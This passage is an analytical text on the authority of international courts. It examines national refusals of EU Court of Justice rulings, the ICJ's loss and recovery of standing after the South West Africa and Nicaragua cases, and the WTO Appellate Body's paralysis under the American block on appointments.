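A government that dislikes a ruling can refuse to comply, or it can join others in overriding the ruling by changing the law. Amending ordinary EU legislation usually requires a proposal from the Commission and a qualified majority of governments (a large majority weighted by population or votes), while amending the treaties requires every government to agree.

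In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (2008), Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla tested whether these threats influence the judges. They split rulings from 1987 to 1997 into separate legal issues and recorded which side other governments had supported in their briefs, giving larger states more weight. The side with more government support won more often, even after they accounted for the Advocate General's opinion, their rough measure of which side had the better legal case.

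Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override* (2012) and rejected that conclusion. They argued that the governments filing briefs hardly ever had enough votes to change the law, so the threat of override was not credible. In their analysis, the Commission's position predicted the outcome much better than the governments' positions did. They also argued that the Court continued in the same direction even when governments did act against a ruling.

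In the *Barber* case of 1990, the Court held that men and women must receive equal treatment in occupational pensions. Governments feared enormous claims for past years, so they attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited claims to benefits earned after the date of the judgment. The Court applied that limit, but in 1994 it held that the protocol did not restrict claims by workers whom a pension scheme had excluded altogether. Governments had reduced the cost of one ruling, but they had not stopped the Court from developing the law.

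The 2008 result has another possible explanation. Governments may be more willing to file a brief when the law is on their side, in which case they and the judges would agree even if no judge felt pressure. Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin addressed this problem in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (2016), using new data on references from 1997 to 2008. They compared issues on which governments could override the Court by qualified majority with issues that required unanimity. If briefs merely reflected the quality of the legal arguments, they should predict rulings equally well in both groups. Larsson and Naurin found that the Court followed governments' positions more closely where an override was easier.

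This is the best evidence that judges do take the threat into account, although the two groups of cases may differ in other ways. It is also compatible with much of what Stone Sweet and Brunell found, because a court can soften particular rulings when a large coalition opposes it and still extend its case law over several decades.

### Four open refusals

In January 2012, the Czech Constitutional Court became the first court to declare a judgment of the Court of Justice invalid for exceeding its powers. The case concerned pensions for people who had worked for Slovak employers before Czechoslovakia split. The Constitutional Court had required a supplement for Czech citizens. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which found the supplement discriminatory. The Constitutional Court replied that EU law did not cover pensions from a dissolved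 common state. It had tried to explain its position in a letter to the Court of Justice, which sent the letter back. Much of the quarrel was between the two Czech courts, as the Supreme Administrative Court had used the reference against the Constitutional Court.

In December 2016, Denmark's Supreme Court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling. The company Ajos had denied a severance payment to a dismissed employee because he qualified for a pension, as Danish law allowed. The Court of Justice ruled that the Danish rule violated an unwritten EU principle against age discrimination and that Danish judges must not apply the rule. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that Denmark's Act of accession did not allow such unwritten principles to override Danish law in disputes between private parties. Parliament had already changed the rule in 2015, so the refusal mainly affected older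 claims.

Germany's refusal involved much more money. The Federal Constitutional Court had asked whether the European Central Bank (ECB) could lawfully buy government bonds on a huge scale, and in 2018 the Court of Justice said it could. In May 2020 the German judges held, by seven to one, that this answer was incomprehensible and did not bind them. Unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part. The ECB supplied documents through the Bundesbank, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank never withdrew. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law.

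Poland differed because its government supported the refusal. The Law and Justice party, in office from 2015, had reorganised the judiciary, and Polish judges used references to the Court to challenge the new appointments and disciplinary rules. In judgments of July and October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the Court's temporary orders on the judiciary and ruled that Polish judges could not review whether other judges had been properly appointed. It also declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Court interpreted them, incompatible with the constitution.

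In October 2021 the Court used a power that few international courts have and fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend disciplinary rules for judges, including those that gave a special chamber of the Supreme Court its powers. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money, about €320 million in total, from EU funds due to the country. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, and in April 2023 the Court halved the daily fine because Poland had partly complied. The fines may have contributed to these changes, but the Commission was also withholding much larger sums from Poland's pandemic recovery fund, so the effect of the fines alone is hard to measure.

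On 18 December 2025, the Court ruled that both of the tribunal's 2021 judgments violated EU law and that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to escape the EU's shared values. It also held that the tribunal was not an independent court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three judges and its president (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, notes that the ruling rules out two grounds for resisting the primacy of EU law: constitutional identity and the claim that the Court has exceeded its powers.

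*Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (Brussels Signal, 2025), an opinion piece by a Polish lawyer, objects that the member states never gave the Court the final word on such matters. The objection is serious because the Court is judging the limits of its own power. The Court answers that EU law would vary between countries if each national court set those limits, and that judges with doubts can refer questions to it. Neither side can prove its case to the other, since one starts from a national constitution and the other from the EU treaties. The practical outcome depends on which side judges and officials follow.

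By 2025 Poland had a different government, which wanted to follow the Court. *What goes around comes around* (Diritti Comparati) reports that it withdrew the country's defence and accepted the Commission's complaints. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, called the Luxembourg court "also a Polish court" (Polskie Radio, *EU court ruling reignites row over Poland’s Constitutional Tribunal*, 2025). A former Law and Justice prime minister condemned the ruling as a "usurpation" (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court*, 2025). Żurek also said that the ruling obliges the state to change the tribunal. That statement recognises a duty to comply, which is the first half of Alter and colleagues' test. The second half, meaningful action, was harder to meet because both recent presidents had opposed efforts to restore the tribunal's independence.

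### Lost authority or a limit to it?

If these refusals had damaged the Court's authority, judges in the same countries might have stopped consulting it. As a rough check, the table uses the Court's annual figures to compare the four years before each refusal with the four years after, leaving out the year of the refusal.

| Refusal | References before | References after | Change | Change across all states |
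|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 2012 | 14 | 26 | +86% | +28% |
| Denmark, 2016 | 31 | 18 | −42% | +34% |
| Germany, 2020 | 425 | 364 | −14% | 0% |
| Poland, 2021 | 130 | 197 | +52% | −4% |

Czech and Polish judges consulted the Court more often after the refusals. Danish references fell, which could mean that lower courts followed the Supreme Court's example, but the drop was only 13 cases and may be chance. German courts referred unusually many cases in 2017 and 2019, which makes the later decline look larger. The latest figures are also slightly lower because some subjects, such as value added tax, moved to the EU's General Court from October 2024.

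Polish courts sent the Court of Justice 63 references in 2025, the most since Poland joined the EU in 2004. *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, by the Court's deputy registrar, Gaudissart, reports that more than half concerned unfair contract terms or consumer credit. Polish judges therefore still treated the Court as the authority on bank loans after their Constitutional Tribunal had rejected its authority over the judiciary. Judges across the EU sent 645 references in 2025, slightly more than the previous record of 641 in 2019. The Court kept 580 of them and passed 65 to the General Court.

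The Czech, Danish and German refusals look more like limits on the Court's authority than a loss of it. Each concerned a point on which a high court believed that EU law had never taken precedence over its own constitution, and none led to a general refusal to apply EU law. High courts can also defend such limits without defying the Court of Justice. In 2015 the Court of Justice told Italian judges to disregard time limits that were letting people accused of serious tax fraud escape trial. Italy's Constitutional Court sent a new reference warning that this could violate the principle that criminal punishment must have a clear basis in law. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted an exception for cases where disregarding the time limits would violate that principle. The Italian court's reference led to a change in EU law, which the Danish Supreme Court's refusal did not.

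The dispute with Poland exposed a more dangerous weakness because it concerned the independence of national judges. The Court needs these judges to be able to refer questions to it and apply its answers without losing their posts. Fines can put pressure on a government that threatens the judges, but the Court cannot appoint or protect them itself.

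## The International Court of Justice: authority lost and recovered

Only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ, and national courts cannot send it questions, so it cannot work through national judges as the Luxembourg court does. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the ICJ's fifteen judges for nine-year terms. The court decides disputes and gives advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from UN bodies.

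### How states consent

The Court can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so in a special agreement, which submits one existing dispute, often over a border. They can also join a treaty, such as the Genocide Convention, with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. A state can also make an optional declaration accepting jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has made one.

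In 2024, 74 of the 193 UN members had optional declarations in force, compared with fewer than 50 of 159 in 1986. Many of these declarations exclude sensitive subjects, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one.

A government that distrusts the Court seldom has to defy it. It can withdraw its declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, refuse to give the Court jurisdiction in new treaties, and settle its disputes elsewhere. A long decline in new cases can be an early sign that the Court is losing authority, although it may also mean that states have fewer suitable disputes or prefer another forum.

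### South West Africa

South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, since the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The mandate required it to promote the inhabitants' welfare. In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa for breaching that duty, above all by imposing apartheid. In 1962 the Court ruled, by eight votes to seven, that it could hear the case.

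On 18 July 1966, after four more years of argument, the Court held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in how South Africa treated the people of South West Africa, so it did not rule on apartheid. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote. Of the majority that had upheld the Court's jurisdiction in 1962, one judge had died and another was ill. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, whom many expected to support the applicants, did not sit.

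Many African and Asian governments concluded that the Court would protect white rule on a technicality. In October 1966, the General Assembly itself ended South Africa's mandate over South West Africa. No state south of the Sahara took part in another case between states at the Court until Burkina Faso and Mali submitted a border dispute in 1983.

The table counts new contentious cases in the Court's own list, including requests to interpret or revise earlier judgments.

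| Period | New cases | Average per year | UN members at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–59 | 33 | 2.5 | 82 |
| 1960–66 | 4 | 0.6 | 122 |
| 1967–79 | 11 | 0.8 | 152 |
| 1980–89 | 13 | 1.3 | 159 |
| 1990–99 | 35 | 3.5 | 188 |
| 2000–09 | 24 | 2.4 | 192 |
| 2010–19 | 30 | 3.0 | 193 |

The judgment cannot have caused the original fall in cases, since states had already brought no new ones after June 1962, but it may help explain why the shortage lasted. A second problem was that defendants stayed away. In seven of the eleven cases filed between 1967 and 1979, the defendant (Iceland, France, India, Turkey or Iran) refused to appear. France also withdrew its optional declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over its nuclear tests in the Pacific.

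The Court repaired some of the damage in 1971, when it advised the Security Council, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's continued presence in Namibia was illegal and that South Africa had to leave. South Africa refused, and Namibia became independent only in 1990, but the Court had taken the position that African governments had wanted in 1966.

### Nicaragua v United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and its agents laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984, expecting Nicaragua to sue, the American government announced that its optional declaration of 1946 would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later. But the United States had promised in the declaration to give six months' notice of termination, and the Court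 held it to that promise.

The United States also argued that Nicaragua had never validly consented. Nicaragua had made a declaration in 1929 accepting the jurisdiction of the ICJ's predecessor, but had not completed the ratification. In November 1984 the Court ruled by 11 votes to 5 that the declaration was sufficient for jurisdiction. By 14 to 2, it found a separate basis for jurisdiction in a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The first ruling was more controversial because it relied on a contested reading of incomplete paperwork in a case about the use of force.

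The United States announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. In October it gave notice that it was ending its declaration altogether, effective the following April. The Court went on without it, and on 27 June 1986 held by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua and used force against it. The Court rejected the defence that the United States was helping to protect El Salvador, and ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had voted for $100 million in aid to the Contras.

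The UN Charter allows a state to ask the Security Council to enforce an ICJ judgment. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed one resolution in July 1986 and another in October, though eleven members voted in favour each time. The General Assembly then called for full compliance by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions, but it had no power to enforce this. In 1990, Nicaragua's voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government that wanted good relations with Washington. The new government dropped the case in September 1991, before the Court had set the amount of compensation, and the United States never paid.

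### What other governments could learn from the defeat

In Carrubba and Gabel's account of cautious judges, having its ruling ignored should have damaged the Court. But the states watching the case probably knew already that the Court could not make a superpower obey. The case also showed them that its judges would rule against one, which had been in real doubt since 1966. For a small state deciding whether to sue a larger one, the judges' willingness to rule against a superpower could matter more than the Court's inability to enforce the ruling.

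Later cases fit this explanation. Nicaragua became one of the Court's most frequent users. In 1989 the Pacific island state of Nauru sued Australia over land ruined by phosphate mining. The Court accepted jurisdiction, and in 1993 Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars. Governments with little influence in other international institutions brought many of the cases of the 1990s.

The Nicaragua judgment probably removed one reason for states to stay away from the Court, but no one can separate its effect from other changes at the time. Burkina Faso and Mali had submitted their border dispute before Nicaragua sued, so the judgment did not prompt that case. The Cold War was also ending, and in 1989 the Soviet Union, long hostile to the Court, accepted its jurisdiction under six human rights treaties. In the same year, the UN set up a fund to help poorer states with legal costs.

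The United States also kept using the Court. In February 1987, less than eight months after the judgment, it sued Italy there over the seizure of an American-owned factory. It no longer accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in advance, but it still accepted jurisdiction where a treaty or agreement covered the dispute. It kept to that position until it began withdrawing from some of those treaty clauses as well, as it did after *Avena*.

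### Posner's thesis of decline

The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in *The Decline of the International Court of Justice* (2004) that states, especially the major powers, were using the Court less. His companion article, introduced in Opinio Juris' *Bias and Decline at the International Court of Justice* (2005), found that judges favoured the countries that had appointed them and countries of similar wealth. If governments expect such bias, powerful states have little reason to submit disputes they might settle better through diplomacy.

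The caseload since then only partly supports him. States filed 30 cases in the 2010s, nearly as many as in the 1990s, and the 1990s total includes ten that Yugoslavia brought on one day against NATO members. But the UN has more than twice as many members as in 1959. New cases per 100 members, counting membership at the end of each period, averaged about 3.1 a year in 1947–59 and 1.6 a year in 2010–19. The Court has recovered from its low point, but by this measure states still use it only about half as often as in its first years.

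*Explaining the Decreased Use of International Courts* tests several possible reasons why the ten largest economies in particular use the Court less, including biased judges and the growth of other tribunals. It finds evidence for another reason, that the growth of UN membership has made states' institutions more diverse. If that is right, the great powers could be using the Court less even if it works as well as before.

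The number of pending cases is even more encouraging. There were 20 in 2023, according to the United Nations press release *International Court of Justice Docket Reflects Legal Questions Concerning All Humanity*. The International Court of Justice (2024) reported 23 in October 2024, and its president reported 25 in May 2025. In October 2026 he told the General Assembly that the docket remained at a record level, with 24 contentious cases, according to the Syrian news agency SANA. Eighty-eight states had taken part in proceedings of some kind during the year under review.

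Pending cases are a poor measure of demand, however, because they accumulate when a court is slow. According to the same report, the Court had held hearings in five cases since August 2025 and delivered one judgment, on a request to intervene, and two advisory opinions. New filings measure demand better, and they have risen much less steeply than the number of pending cases.

### Compliance in border cases and in wars

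Governments have obeyed most of the Court's final judgments. Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* quotes commentators who observe that open defiance is very rare, but the Court's registrar warned that compliance is often hard to establish. For example, a government may announce that it accepts a judgment but not withdraw its troops.

Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, disputes critics' long-standing claim that the Court's troubles come from cases in which the defendant never clearly agreed to be sued. He also disputes the idea that the Court has been in a long decline. The Bakassi peninsula dispute is one of the best examples supporting his view. Cameroon sued Nigeria on the basis of both countries' optional declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, and Nigeria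 objected to jurisdiction and lost. Nigeria at first protested when the Court awarded the peninsula to Cameroon in 2002, but with UN mediation it withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008.

Compliance is much worse with provisional measures, the urgent orders that the Court issues to protect the parties' rights until it reaches judgment. The Court held in 2001 that these orders are binding. Since then, governments have asked for them during wars and crises, when the evidence is incomplete and the defendant may dispute the Court's jurisdiction.

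| Order | What the Court required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste v Australia, March 2014 | Keep seized legal documents sealed | Australia kept them sealed and returned them in 2015 |
| India v Pakistan, May 2017 | Do not execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian convicted of spying, while the case continues | Pakistan did not execute him |
| The Gambia v Myanmar, January 2020 | Prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya and report regularly | Myanmar filed reports, but UN investigators continued to document abuses |
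| Ukraine v Russia, March 2022 | Suspend military operations in Ukraine | Russia rejected the order and continued its invasion |
| Armenia v Azerbaijan, February 2023 | Ensure free movement along the road to Nagorno-Karabakh | The blockade continued until Azerbaijan took the region in September |
| South Africa v Israel, May 2024 | Halt any offensive in Rafah that could inflict on Palestinians in Gaza conditions bringing about their physical destruction | Israel continued, and maintained that its operation did not breach the order |
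| Guyana v Venezuela, May 2025 | Hold no elections in the disputed Essequibo territory | Venezuela elected a governor for it that month, with polling stations outside the territory |

These orders are a selection, so they don't show how often states comply. But they fit the repeated-game reasoning, since sealing documents or delaying an execution is a much smaller concession for a government than abandoning a military campaign. The Security Council is of little help in such cases, as it was for Nicaragua, because Russia can veto any resolution against itself and the United States can veto any against Israel.

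Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, write that states increasingly turn to the Court while compliance with its judgments is under growing pressure. Both can be true if some governments sue for reasons other than compliance. A ruling can justify sanctions, influence arms sales or support an ally's diplomacy even if the defendant ignores it. A growing caseload would then show that governments value the Court's judgment, but not that they accept a duty to obey it.

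### Opinions that bind no one

Advisory opinions avoid the problem of consent, because a UN body asks the question and no state is a defendant. On 23 July 2025 the Court gave its opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly had requested on the initiative of the Pacific state of Vanuatu. At the hearings, 96 states and 11 organisations spoke. The judges advised unanimously that countries could be breaking international law if they failed to act to protect the climate (Los Angeles Times, *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected*, 2026).

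That opinion will have practical force only if other people use it, such as judges in national climate cases or diplomats negotiating emission cuts. A government can also reject an opinion immediately, as Israel did in October 2025 when the Court advised on the country's obligations towards the UN and Palestinians under occupation (UN News, 2025, interview with the Court's president).

### The Committee of Experts and the right to strike

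The latest opinion concerns the Committee of Experts of the International Labour Organization (ILO), another oversight body with no power to compel. The ILO is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. The Committee of Experts, founded in 1926 and now made up of 20 independent specialists, reads governments' reports on how they apply the labour treaties they have joined, and publishes non-binding observations on serious problems. The Committee on Standards, a separate group of government, employer and worker delegates, then picks some of these cases for discussion at the ILO's annual conference.

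Convention No. 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, does not mention strikes. The Experts gradually read a right to strike into it. According to the Court's 2026 advisory opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, they said in 1959 that banning strikes might conflict with the treaty, and in 1992 they stated firmly that unions' right to organise their activities includes strikes. Most governments that had joined the treaty accepted this reading. Kiribati told the Experts that it had amended its strike law after they asked for changes. The European and Inter-American human rights courts cited the ILO's interpretation in their own judgments.

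Employers' delegates had challenged the Experts' reading since 1989, and in 2012 they refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike. They argued that the ILO's constitution gives the ICJ the power to interpret treaties, so the Experts had no authority to create a right that the text did not contain. The two sides could not agree on a list of cases, and the Committee on Standards discussed none that year. In 2013 the employers asked the Experts to state in their reports that their views were neither authoritative nor binding. From 2012 onwards the Committee on Standards left the right to strike out of its conclusions.

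The Experts' formal powers had not changed, they continued to publish the same findings, and most governments still accepted the interpretation. But the employers had blocked the next step, the public discussion that put pressure on governments to respond. An unenforceable finding is vulnerable at this stage if the body that follows it up works by agreement.

Negotiations failed for a decade. In July 2023 the workers' side formally asked the ILO to refer the dispute to the ICJ, and on 10 November the Governing Body, the ILO's executive, voted to do so. Thirty-six governments supported the request, according to Third World Network. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* points out that the Governing Body had never before asked the ICJ for an opinion. The International Organisation of Employers' *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* objected that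 employers and many governments had wanted to settle the scope of the right through talks inside the ILO.

On 21 May 2026, the Court advised by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. It relied mainly on the convention's wording and purpose, and on two UN human rights treaties that most of the convention's parties have also joined. It did not decide how far the right extends or when governments may restrict it.

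Borrowing a phrase from a 2010 judgment about the UN's Human Rights Committee, the International Court of Justice said that it may give "great weight" to what the ILO's supervisory bodies, including the Experts, say about the convention. But it used their views only as a supplementary means of interpretation, to confirm a conclusion it had already reached, and added that it was in no way obliged to follow them.

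It is still formally undecided whether the Experts may interpret the convention at all. The workers' original request had included that question, but the Governing Body removed it before the vote, and the Court declined to restore it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the world unite and strike* asks whether the Court, in its treatment of the supervisory bodies, answered the question by not answering it.

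In *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, the labour lawyers Novitz and Hendy (2026) read the phrase as recognition for the ILO's supervisors and contrast it with the approach of recent British governments. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) also thinks the opinion resolves the deadlock, but argues that the Court should have tied its reasoning more closely to what states had consented to. That criticism could matter in practice, since a government that dislikes the result can say it never agreed to it.

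The opinion takes away the employers' main legal argument, that the right to strike has no basis in the treaty. They can still contest the scope of the right in each case, and most disputes about strikes concern its scope. The Governing Body is due to consider its response in November 2026. If the Committee on Standards again discusses strike cases and includes the right in its conclusions, that will be a clearer sign that the Experts have regained their authority.

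## The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body: authority disabled by one member

The employers who opposed the ILO's Committee of Experts blocked discussion of its findings, but the committee kept working. The United States went further at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade agreements among 166 members. The WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, has had too few judges to hear a new case since December 2019 because the United States refuses to agree to appointments. The United States could do this without leaving the WTO or changing a treaty.

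### When the losing side had a veto

From 1948 to 1994, governments brought trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner. A panel, usually of three trade experts, heard the complaint and wrote a report. The report had no legal force until GATT's members adopted it by consensus, meaning no member objected. Since the losing government was a member, it could block the ruling against it.

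Most losing governments did not block the reports against them. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) covers the 207 complaints filed up to the end of 1989. Members adopted most panel reports, and about 90 per cent of valid complaints ended with the complaining government at least partly satisfied. Governments had a reason for restraint, because a government that blocked a report as defendant could expect the other side to do the same the next time it complained.

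The success rate partly reflects the cases that governments chose to bring. Horlick (2003), in *Economic Sanctions in the GATT/WTO World Trading System*, notes that some disputes could be brought only after 1995, because the losing side would certainly have blocked them before. Governments also became less reluctant to block reports over time. Chang (2007), in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, tries to explain a surge of blocked reports in the 1980s, and suggests that governments had more incentive to block a report when its legal reasoning was controversial. In 1993 and 1994 the European Community blocked two reports against its rules on banana imports.

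### The change in 1995

The WTO's founding agreements reversed the rule. As *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* describes, members now adopt a report automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser can first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose reports take effect the same way. A government that does not comply within a reasonable period may face retaliation, usually higher tariffs on its exports. Denying the winner permission to retaliate also requires a consensus.

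The Appellate Body has seven members, who serve four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them hear each appeal. The full WTO membership, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, appoints them by consensus. Any one government can therefore block an appointment, even though the negotiators had removed its veto over rulings. Pelc, a political scientist, argues that the Appellate Body's creation was far from certain and that governments largely failed to foresee how it would develop. This may explain why they accepted the arrangement.

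The United States and four Latin American countries brought the banana dispute again under the new system. The Appellate Body ruled against the European rules in 1997, and this time the Europeans could not block the result. In 1999 the WTO authorized the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs worth $191 million a year, but the parties did not agree on a final settlement until 2009.

### Authority within a few years

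Governments brought far more cases to the WTO than they had under GATT. Horlick counted 275 by December 2002 and put the rate at almost ten times GATT's, though Hudec's total of 207 GATT complaints in 42 years implies closer to seven times. Losing governments appealed about two-thirds of panel reports, so the Appellate Body was soon ruling on issues in most areas of trade law.

Compliance was also high. Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal affairs division, reported in 2007 that losing governments had almost always promised to comply and in most cases had already done so. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against President George W. Bush's tariffs on imported steel, and he lifted them within a month. The case is evidence that the system worked, but weaker evidence that Washington felt a duty to obey, because the EU had threatened to retaliate against more than $2 billion of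 American exports.

In other cases, a government has for decades accepted a duty to comply without fully meeting it. At a meeting in April 2026, the United States presented its latest status report on a steel dispute that Japan won in 2001, the 269th addendum to the original report. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the administration would "confer with the U.S. Congress" about the part it had not yet complied with.

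The Appellate Body built up case law. In 1996 it held that adopted reports create legitimate expectations, so later panels should take them into account where relevant. In 2008 it went further, saying that panels should resolve the same legal question in the same way unless they have "cogent reasons" not to. Trade lawyers could then use past reports to advise clients, and officials could judge whether a planned measure would survive a challenge.

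*The Extensive (but Fragile) Authority of the WTO Appellate Body* (Shaffer, Elsig and Puig, 2016) argues that the Appellate Body's authority became extensive almost immediately and later showed signs of fragility. The three reached this view before the crisis. International Law Reporter posted the abstract of a draft in November 2014, eighteen months before the United States vetoed a sitting member's second term.

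The Appellate Body was fragile in large part because the WTO's other institutions were weak. In theory, three-quarters of the members can adopt an interpretation that overrides a ruling. In practice, the WTO works by consensus, and the governments that benefit from a ruling have no reason to give it up. The Doha Round of negotiations, which began in 2001, never produced a general revision of the rules. A government that objected to a line of cases could therefore do little except put pressure on the Appellate Body.

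The balance of power was also changing. China joined the WTO in 2001 and learned to use its dispute system, winning cases that limited American and European duties on Chinese exports. *Comment on Shaffer/Gao*, a response to a study of China's trade lawyers, connects these victories to an American backlash against the Appellate Body.

The subtitle of Shah's *Much Ado about Nothing* (2022), a critical review of the 2016 article, refers to the Appellate Body's "lack of authority". By Alter and colleagues' test, that description does not fit the years before 2019, when governments repeatedly changed laws after losing. The body had authority in fact, but one government could stop it from exercising that authority.

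### How the bench emptied

In 2011 President Barack Obama's administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American member. In May 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, openly citing his rulings. American officials objected that reports he had helped write discussed questions the judges did not need to answer. In *What's at Stake with the Appellate Body Reappointment Controversy* (2016), Elsig, Pollack and Shaffer warned that the independence of international judges generally was at risk, because members who wanted a second term now had a reason to avoid offending Washington.

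The Obama administration accepted a replacement for Chang that November, so the bench was full at the start of 2017. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, whoever the candidate was.

| Date | Event | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's second term ends | 6 |
| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigns to become South Korea's trade minister | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ends | 4 |
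| September 2018 | Shree Servansing leaves after the United States refuses him a second term | 3 |
| December 2019 | The terms of Ujal Singh Bhatia and Thomas Graham end | 1 |
| November 2020 | Hong Zhao's term ends | 0 |

The Appellate Body lost its quorum on 11 December 2019, when Zhao was the only member left. President Joe Biden's administration kept the block in place, so the policy has continued under both American parties.

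Some critics of the block had proposed a single, longer term for each member. That would stop a government from punishing a sitting member by denying them a second term, as happened to Chang. It would not have kept the Appellate Body's seats filled after 2017, because a government could still veto every first appointment.

### Appeals with nobody to hear them

Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and the report stays without legal force indefinitely. Trade officials call this an "appeal into the void". *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) explains that such an appeal spares the loser any legal consequences, because WTO remedies apply only to the future and the winner may retaliate only after the full appeals process.

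The losing side can in effect veto rulings again, and more easily than before. Under GATT, a government had to object openly to a ruling, but now it only has to use its treaty right to appeal. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* points out that losing governments could have limited the damage by letting members adopt panel reports, but they generally appealed instead. Indonesia did so in 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on nickel ore exports.

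Sources differ on the number of such appeals. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division gave a total of 25 in September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The encyclopaedia article *Appellate Body* attributes a figure of 32 in April 2025 to the WTO. The higher figure may include about ten appeals that were already pending when the Appellate Body lost its quorum.

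The United States has itself appealed to the Appellate Body that it keeps from functioning. On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled that tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidises clean energy, broke three WTO agreements by favouring products made in America. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States appealed the ruling on 24 February and, at about the same time, blocked for the 95th time a proposal to fill the body's vacancies. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, sees a contradiction between that appeal and demands in the WTO's reform talks for new limits on other countries' subsidies.

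Panels still hear disputes, and some governments accept their rulings. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* counted 22 new disputes in the two years to March 2026. Over the same period, members adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight others themselves. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* sees such continued use as a sign that governments trust panels even without an appeal stage, and warns against nostalgia for the old system.

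Other governments put off the decision. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked for more time before members consider a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, and are still negotiating. An unadopted report can influence a settlement, but the losing side negotiates knowing that it can still block the report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

Members nevertheless bring fewer disputes than they once did. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) gives 55 new cases between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, or about eight a year, compared with about 34 a year in the WTO's first eight years. The decline began before 2019, so the loss of appeals cannot explain all of it.

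### The American complaints and the replies

The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never accepted, which the WTO's dispute settlement rules forbid. The US trade representative's office presents this as a matter of sovereignty, since Congress did not approve the resulting rules. The longest quarrel concerned "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on dumped imports, which are goods sold below their normal price.

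Suppose a product sells for $100 at home, and a company exports three units to the United States for $90, $100 and $110. The average export price is also $100, so there is no dumping. With zeroing, American officials counted the extra $10 on the $110 sale as zero instead of letting it offset the $90 sale. That left a shortfall of $10 on exports worth $300, and so a duty of about 3.3 per cent.

The Appellate Body condemned zeroing in a series of cases, although the Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention it by name and requires panels to accept any permissible interpretation that national authorities adopt. It reversed several panels that had sided with the United States, reasoning that officials must calculate dumping for the product as a whole and so cannot leave some of the sales out. Defenders of the Appellate Body also stress how vague the agreements are, according to the Congressional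 Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. Judges who apply vague wording have to choose a meaning, but this defense is less persuasive where the treaty requires them to respect a national authority's choice.

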